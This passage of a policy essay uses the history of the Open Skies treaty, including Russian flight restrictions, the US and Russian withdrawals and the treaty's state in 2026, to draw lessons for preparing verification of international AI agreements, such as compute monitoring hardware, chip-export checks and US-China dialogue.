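The point about commercial pictures grew stronger with time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, where Bell then worked, itself notes that companies sell satellite pictures with a resolution of 25 centimetres, sharper than the treaty allows. Governments can also share those pictures freely. But buyers depend on the company and on whatever its satellites have photographed. Bell and Wier think smaller allies would hate to depend on Washington for their pictures, and note that several were paying for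 new aircraft and digital cameras.

Some critics also worried about Russian flights over the United States. Russia had a digital camera approved for one type of aircraft in 2014 and applied for another in 2016. That year the head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that Russia might gain an unfair advantage by processing digital pictures. In September 2018 the United States blocked approval of a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, then dropped its objection. Bell and Wier have the better argument, since American experts had examined the equipment and found that it met the rules, and Russia could buy sharper commercial pictures and process those.

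The critics had a stronger complaint about places where Russia restricted flights. One was Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. After a Polish aircraft zigzagged across it in 2014 and disrupted air traffic, Russia limited flights there to 500 kilometres, a restriction with no basis in the treaty. At its minimum height, the invented camera described earlier would photograph a strip 2.8 kilometres wide, so a 500-kilometre flight would cover about 9 percent of Kaliningrad at the best resolution. Cameras pointing sideways would cover more, but in less detail.

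The dispute over Georgia came from a rule that flights must stay ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. Russia recognises two breakaway regions of Georgia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states, so it barred aircraft from a strip along its border with them. Most governments consider both regions part of Georgia, a treaty member, so in their view the rule did not apply. The strip was small, but Georgia could not accept it without seeming to concede that it had lost the regions.

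Georgia then refused to support any distribution of flights that included a Russian one over its territory, according to BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre. Members decide by consensus, so no regular flights took place anywhere in 2018. Bell and Wier also blame the United States for not working out a solution with its partners beforehand.

Bell and Wier point out that most of Russia stayed open and that the members settled some disputes, including one about the height of flights over Chechnya. The area left open isn't a very good measure, though, because Kaliningrad matters more to its neighbours than a similar area of Siberia. In September 2019 Russia also refused to let an American and Canadian flight observe a military exercise, the sort of activity the treaty was meant to reveal.

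The United States answered with restrictions of its own in Hawaii and Alaska. It had also neglected its equipment. It flew its missions over Russia in aircraft from the 1960s, and in 2017 it could not complete about a third of the missions it had planned there. In 2018 Congress provided nearly $150 million for two replacement aircraft, so the United States still seemed likely to stay in the treaty.

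### The exits

On 21 May 2020 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Shephard Media's *US pulls out of Treaty on Open Skies* quotes him as saying of the Russians, "Until they adhere we will pull out." Russia denied breaking the treaty. Members must give six months' notice, and the American withdrawal took effect on 22 November, according to Jennings's *US formally withdraws from Open Skies treaty*. The United States promised to share some of its intelligence with European allies to make up for the loss.

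After the United States left, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but the remaining members could still photograph Russia and might pass the pictures to the United States. Russia asked them to guarantee that they would not share the pictures, and did not get a guarantee it would accept. In January 2021 its foreign ministry announced that Russia would leave too, because the American exit had "significantly upended the balance of interests" (Levant News' *Russia withdraws from Open Skies Treaty after US departure*).

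President Biden's government told Moscow in May that it would not rejoin the treaty. President Putin signed Russia's withdrawal into law on 7 June (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*), and Russia left that December.

Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine. Commercial satellites had photographed the build-up for months, and newspapers had printed the pictures. European governments that doubted an invasion was coming could see the tanks, but they did not believe Putin would use them. More aerial photographs would probably not have convinced them, a problem the CIA had foreseen in 1955.

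### The treaty in 2026

The treaty still has 32 members, nearly all of them European. Germany's foreign ministry reported in June 2026 that Germany took part in 12 observation and training flights in 2025. None went over Russia or Belarus. Seven were German flights over other NATO countries, such as Norway, Canada and Romania. Two went over Georgia, two went over Bosnia and Herzegovina, and one was a Bosnian flight over Germany and its neighbours. Germany also lends its Airbus to partners that have no suitable aircraft.

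These flights keep the crews trained and the procedures working. But Norway does not fear a German attack, so most of the flights do little to reduce the danger the treaty was written to address.

Belarus is the only remaining member that has hostile relations with most of the others, and it takes no active part. A Belarusian diplomat told the members' review conference in October 2025 that his country had no observation aircraft or trained staff because it had relied on Russia. It had asked Germany and Romania about hiring an aircraft, but they had refused to discuss it under the current circumstances (BelTA's *MFA* (2025)). He added that other countries might be thinking of leaving, and that the two exits had cut the treaty's area by 80 percent. The true figure is closer to 60 percent, since Canada and Greenland are still covered.

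*Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna* (Karimkhanov, 2025) reports that members discussed better procedures and technical standards at the same conference. Such improvements would help if Russia and the United States ever came back. Both would probably have to reapply, and since members decide on applications by consensus, Ukraine or Georgia could keep Russia out.

### What lateness cost

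Agreed observation flights would have been most useful to the United States between 1955 and 1960. Once it had satellites, the later decades of delay did it much less harm.

The European allies went without their own pictures of the Soviet Union for far longer. But Eisenhower's offer did not include them, so Soviet acceptance in 1955 would not have given them any right to fly. In that respect the 1992 treaty was better than an agreement in 1955 would have been.

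The wait after 1992 is harder to excuse. In those years Russian troops were leaving Central Europe, governments were destroying thousands of tanks under the CFE treaty, and Moscow was on fairly good terms with the West. Regular flights could have checked the withdrawals and the destruction of the tanks, and members would have had more time to get used to the flights before relations worsened. Official flights began only six years before Russia's war with Georgia, which led to the dispute that later stopped all flights for a year.

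The flights offered some things that satellites could not. Hungary or Norway could choose what to photograph without asking Washington. Officers from rival countries also had to inspect aircraft, agree on routes and spend hours in the same cabin. Researchers in Hamburg, quoted by The Moscow Times (2021), called the shared cabin the treaty's "unique feature". How much trust this created is hard to measure, but it was not enough to save the treaty.

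A flight also needs the host's consent, which makes it a clumsy way to gather intelligence but a useful test of a government's willingness to cooperate. When Russia refused a flight over its military exercise in 2019, the other members learned something about its attitude that satellite pictures could not have shown them.

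## What the case says about preparing AI verification early

In July 1955 the United States had good cameras and almost had a suitable aircraft, but no rules for agreed flights. AI verification in late 2026 is in roughly the opposite position. Researchers have published detailed schemes and a draft agreement, but engineers are still testing the equipment on a few racks of computers.

### What is ready in late 2026

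Most schemes would check computing hardware. Companies train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which sit in large data centres and use a lot of electricity. The other ingredients, data and algorithms, are much easier to copy and hide. An agreement might therefore cap the computation used to train a model, or require countries to declare large training runs in advance.

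*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, sets out one of the fullest plans. In outline, data centres would install hardware built only for verification, which would record evidence of what their chips had done. The governments would set up a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. This shared data centre would check that evidence and report only whether it showed compliance, so neither side would have to hand its models to the other.

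Cryptographers have worked on that last step for decades. As Lawfare explains, one country can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data.

The checkers would need to rerun only a sample of the work. If a country hid forbidden training in 1 percent of its recorded computation, 300 checks of randomly chosen pieces would catch it about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only for data centres that have the hardware, so a country could still cheat in one it had never declared, much as Moscow could have left an airfield off a list of its bases in 1955.

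Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
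| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

For data centres, they think success is possible "within a few years". They make fairly cautious technical assumptions: that companies will be able to spread training over many small data centres, that better algorithms will quickly get more out of the same chips, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. But the estimate depends on serious effort, and in August 2026 Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, still described the people building the verification technology as a small group of engineers.

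The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, has proposed an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). People could go on using today's AI. The coalition would track chips to check on training. Research leaves fewer physical traces than training, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways of checking limits on it.

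Drafting an agreement makes people face questions like those Eisenhower's speech left open. But MIRI's proposal doesn't commit any government, unlike the position NATO's members agreed on in December 1989.

Some equipment is now being tested, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its network taps copy the traffic between machines so that checkers can rerun part of the work and compare the results. Amodo is also working on ways to wipe a computer's memory and analyse its power use. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more reliable than a manufacturer's own.

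Tools for enforcing American export controls may be ready sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which could start in about a year. They think the same checks could help monitor a future international agreement. That would fit the history of Open Skies, where most of the technical knowledge available by 1989 came from intelligence work, not from the proposal. But China may be slow to trust a tool that the United States built to deny it chips.

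If governments agreed to pause AI training tomorrow, they could not yet rely on any of this equipment. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that governments would probably have to shut data centres down and send in inspectors, and that the new tools would let them turn the machines back on. On this account, a pause without the tools would be much more expensive, and governments would be less likely to agree to one.

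### What governments and companies want

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but they have announced no limits that would need verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats the plan for talks as one of the main results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He left chip export controls out of the proposal.

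Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. By its end, the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which nearly match, except that the American one says "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the word AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the leaders did not reach a formal AI agreement.

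People often suggest modeling the incident channel on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 as a permanent link for messages about nuclear matters. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) says the model could work if Washington and Beijing avoid its limitations. In arms control, such a channel is called a confidence-building measure. It can carry only what each government chooses to report, so it could start long before anyone had equipment to check the reports.

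Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Udinmwen (2026), they agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how this would work. Their most specific agreement is about weapons, the one subject in the table where even five years of work would bring only limited verification.

According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps, including letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, was unimpressed, and noted that none of the steps would slow development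 much by itself.

The wider climate for arms control is poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House sees more momentum for cooperation on AI and has started a project to look for measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept.

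The current situation doesn't quite match any moment in the history of Open Skies. Unlike Moscow, which refused for years to discuss flights over its whole territory, neither government is refusing to discuss AI. But neither has accepted foreign inspectors in its data centres, whereas Gorbachev had already accepted them at missile bases when Bush made his offer.

### The case for starting now

Before most of this work existed, Mauricio Baker wrote in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that verification problems might make AI agreements infeasible even if states could agree on the rules. He looked to nuclear arms control for steps that could make verification easier.

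In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), nuclear weapons policy specialists Panda and James McKeon tell AI researchers to "prepare technical work now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely." They also want to assemble technical advisers and set up an exchange between verification experts.

They give this advice even though they believe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both at home and abroad, and that the same will be true of AI. If equipment takes years to develop and a government can change its mind in months, anyone who waits for the politics to improve will have nothing to offer when that happens.

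Panda and McKeon also separate two jobs that writers on AI tend to confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian programmes into weapons. Arms control verification lets rival states check that each is keeping its promises to the other. The same data-centre monitor might do either job, but a device that satisfies a national regulator may be unacceptable to a foreign rival. Work on domestic rules will therefore help with international ones only if engineers plan for a hostile user.

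Amodo argues that engineers should develop tools for several possible sets of rules, because nobody knows which ones governments will choose. One tool might prove that a group of chips was only running finished models, not training new ones. Another might prove that the model in use was the one that had passed certain safety tests. Amodo dates the field from a 2020 paper, so it took about six years to get from the first proposals to pilot racks. Amodo builds this equipment and would profit from more spending on it, but the six years are still a good reason not to put the work off.

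The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, makes the stronger claim that rivals could not agree on nuclear red lines until engineers had built the means to verify them. That may be true of some agreements, but technology alone achieved little for Open Skies, whose cameras and aircraft were ready decades before the treaty.

Nuclear test monitoring is a better precedent for early preparation. In 1976 governments at the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how a worldwide network of seismographs could detect nuclear explosions. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with helping to keep the idea of a complete test ban alive when there was "little or no political appetite" for one. Ola Dahlman, one of the group's chairmen, concluded that experts can do the technical groundwork before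 political negotiations begin.

The group worked for two decades, and negotiators built its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. By contrast, no detailed study from the 1950s can be shown to have influenced the Open Skies treaty. The difference may be that the Geneva group never stopped. It had long official mandates, and institutes in many countries contributed people and money, whereas Stassen's project faded after he left the government. However, the test-ban treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

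Amodo and Panda also cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had argued for years over how to measure such explosions, and the experiment helped them settle the dispute. But Gorbachev had already accepted inspection by then, so while the experiment is good evidence that joint trials help governments that want an agreement, it does little to show that trials can persuade governments to seek one.

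### Daley's warning from 1963

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better instruments will settle the argument. His *Proving the Negative* (2026) starts with the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

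There was no lack of research either. Amodo presents Project Vela, the American programme for detecting nuclear tests, as a model, and it was about four years old by then.

Daley is right about where the numbers came from, but the instruments mattered more than his example suggests. The table shows the chance of catching at least one test in a year, assuming that a country secretly carries out five, and that inspectors choose at random among the suspicious tremors and always find proof when they visit the right place.

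| Suspicious tremors in a year, including the five tests | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 31% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

If better seismographs cut the number of suspicious tremors from 100 to 20, Khrushchev's three visits would be more effective than Washington's seven had been with 100. Someone would still have to decide whether a 60 percent chance was enough. Technical work can therefore improve the terms available, but political leaders have to accept them.

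Daley would reply that opponents can always raise the standard for verification. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This method was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, and opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made it look easiest. He expects the same with AI, where opponents could present every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that no agreement is verifiable.

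He also describes a vicious circle in which a country that fears spying allows less access, leaving its rival with more doubt and so more reason to demand access. Better analysis may worsen this and make agreement harder to reach, because the same software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports.

Daley still wants the two sides to test equipment together before their positions harden, and to agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating the tests should cover. Negotiators would then have some evidence to use when someone next raises a hypothetical way to cheat. In the modest agreement he gives as an example, each country would declare its large training runs in advance, and an undeclared run would be a breach. This resembles Stassen's rule requiring advance notice of military movements. Eisenhower left that rule out of his offer, but it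 may be more useful for AI than the part he kept.

### Secrets worth stealing

The transparency-security trade-off is in one respect worse for AI than it was for Open Skies. A monitor with deep access to an AI company's computers might copy the model itself, which a rival could then run, or reveal how the company trained it, whereas a photograph of a bomber does not give a rival the bomber.

AI verification may be less intrusive than aerial inspection in one respect, because a computer can carry out a check and release only a yes or no. A camera above an airfield records whatever is in view, and nobody in 1955 could have built one that reported only whether an attack was coming.

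Even those answers, given once a day for a year, could show when each large training run began and ended. Daley warns that summary reports might also reveal how reliable a country's supply of computing was. He wants the inspected side to be able to see what the verification equipment has collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have found a way to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work against a hostile state.

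The most useful preparation is to have people try to break the verification equipment, including some who work for the other side. In the Open Skies talks, the observed country's right to supply the aircraft was decisive in winning over the Soviet military, because it removed the fear of hidden sensors. An American verification device in a Chinese data centre would raise the same suspicion. Engineers could plan for this now by choosing designs that the host country can build itself or take apart.

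The case supports that advice about ownership quite well, but it offers less evidence about timing. Baker and Shevardnadze settled the aircraft question midway through the negotiations, without a prototype or a trial.

### Watching without consent

Satellites removed much of Washington's need for agreed flights within about five years of Eisenhower's offer. They may not reduce the need for agreement on AI in the same way, because they can photograph bombers at a base but not the computers inside a data centre. Harack and colleagues think states can follow the broad outlines of each other's AI programmes from outside, such as their spending on chips and power, but cannot reliably find out what the computers are doing.

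Spies, hackers and whistleblowers may fill some of that gap. Still, work on cooperative tools for verifying AI is less likely to become redundant than work on agreed observation flights was in 1955, which is a reason to do more of it.

Outside observation would also make the cooperative tools more useful by giving governments a way to check a rival's list, which the Americans lacked in 1955. A government could compare a list of data centres with satellite pictures, electricity use and chip sales. The comparison would work best for large sites. It will miss more if companies learn to train models across many small ones, as Harack and colleagues assume.

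Two governments could practise verification without admitting inspectors to any site. Each would declare its data centres in one region, deliberately leave a few off the list, and see whether the other could find them. They would learn how far they could trust such declarations, and the exercise would reveal little that was not already visible from space.

Open Skies shows fairly clearly that a state loses interest in asking permission to observe another once it can do so without permission. The case cannot show whether AI will stay hard to monitor from outside, because that depends on how computers develop. Anyone planning a long verification programme should therefore check every year or two whether outside monitoring is still hard.

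### Designs that go out of date

Two examples from Open Skies count against working out every detail of AI verification in advance, because technology can change before the plan is used. Three years after Eisenhower's offer, his experts judged that inspection zones would be of little value against a massive surprise attack, because missiles were replacing bombers. The film and magnetic tape specified in the 1992 treaty were going out of use by the time official flights began.

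The treaty's 30-centimetre limit on photographs could stay the same when members moved from film to digital cameras. The negotiators had defined it by how much detail a picture showed on the ground, and left the choice of lens and flying height to the members.

AI has no equally convenient measure. A cap on training computation does not directly limit what a model can do. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to a third of the previous year's level each year. After three years, a model that once needed 27 times the permitted amount would fit under the cap. Daley adds that some models improve without new training by computing for longer when they answer a question. A cap on what models can do would remain effective for longer, but inspectors would need tests that developers could not cheat on.

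The equipment also becomes outdated. Both pilot systems that Amodo describes use chips that Nvidia has since followed with newer designs. A device that copies traffic outside the chip should be easier to move to new hardware than one built into the chip. The first components to build are those that show which model, data and code a computer was using, because inspectors will need to know this under almost any rule.

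Draft text should treat numbers as provisional and say who may change them and how often. The Open Skies treaty handled this badly, because a single member could block new sensors. Daley suggests short cycles of testing and revision, which would suit AI much better than a large study that is then set aside. Of the five comparisons, this is one of the best supported by Open Skies, since the problem appeared in both 1958 and 2002, with quite different technology. AI is advancing faster than cameras or missiles did, so the problem is likely to be worse.

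### How long an opening lasts

The preparation view assumes that a chance to negotiate may be short. Open Skies gives this assumption only mixed support. The delegates finished seven months after the failed coup of August 1991, even though the Soviet Union broke up in the meantime. But relations between Moscow and the West stayed fairly good for years afterwards, so the states could probably have signed somewhat later. The ten years between signature and entry into force did more harm than slow bargaining did.

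When Bush revived Open Skies in 1989, aircraft and cameras were already in service, so the delegates needed time only to agree. An AI agreement might also have to wait for equipment that does not exist yet. The Open Skies talks took just under three years from Bush's speech to the signing. If Harack and colleagues are right about the work still needed, a political opening of that length could close just as the equipment became ready. The missing equipment is a better reason for early technical work on AI verification than anything that happened between 1955 and 1992.

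The history does support employing specialists before they are needed, as Canada had done by 1989. Much of the treaty's procedure came from rules that diplomats and inspectors had been using since the late 1980s. Most of the people behind the 1955 offer were dead or retired by then, and their papers seem to have helped nobody.

Governments could hire AI verification staff now and give them real work, such as running the incident channel or checking chip exports. The evidence for this is decent but narrow, because it rests heavily on the account of John Noble, who ran the Canadian team.

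Draft text such as NATO's paper of December 1989 is most useful while the people who argued over it are still in their jobs. MIRI's draft would need regular revision, and some officials would need to know it well. It could also do harm if governments adopted it too early and then were reluctant to reopen it, as NATO's members were with their paper.

### Public offers and quiet contact

Eisenhower and Bush both made their offers in public, but only Bush got a treaty, so publicity did not decide either case. The difference was that Gorbachev had already promised openness and would have been embarrassed to refuse, while Khrushchev had made no such promise. A public offer puts the most pressure on a government that has already accepted the principle behind it.

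China has done that for one part of AI, by agreeing in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major strikes on its own. China might find it awkward to refuse an American proposal to verify human control of weapons. But nobody has a good way to check that control, so the proposal would be hard to carry out and would look very much like propaganda. Chinese officials could fairly treat it as such.

Bessent's approach in September was closer to what McDonnell recommends for arms control. Bessent put a narrow proposal to Chinese officials in person, left out the most divisive subject, and had an agreement within a week. The channel required little of Beijing, so its quick acceptance does not mean that Beijing would accept inspections as easily.

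How much to publish about the tools is a separate question. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that research on them could serve as a guide for evaders. Daley would make some tests public and give the sensitive ones to a panel that both sides trust, so that the conclusions could be released without revealing the methods. But secrecy can also make agreement harder. The U-2's pictures were secret, so nobody could cite them in favour of agreed flights, and China is unlikely to accept equipment that its own engineers have not been allowed to study.

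Experts are already in unofficial contact. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. The paper discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Such work lets each side hear the other's objections before a president stakes his reputation on a plan.

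A joint trial could follow, perhaps on a single rack in a third country. The closest precedent in the Open Skies talks was the Canadian flight over Hungary in January 1990. It was useful as a demonstration, but the host already liked the idea. A trial that included Chinese engineers would be a harder and therefore more informative test.

Open Skies offers only weak support for quiet contact, because Eisenhower passed up his chance to try it over lunch with Zhukov.
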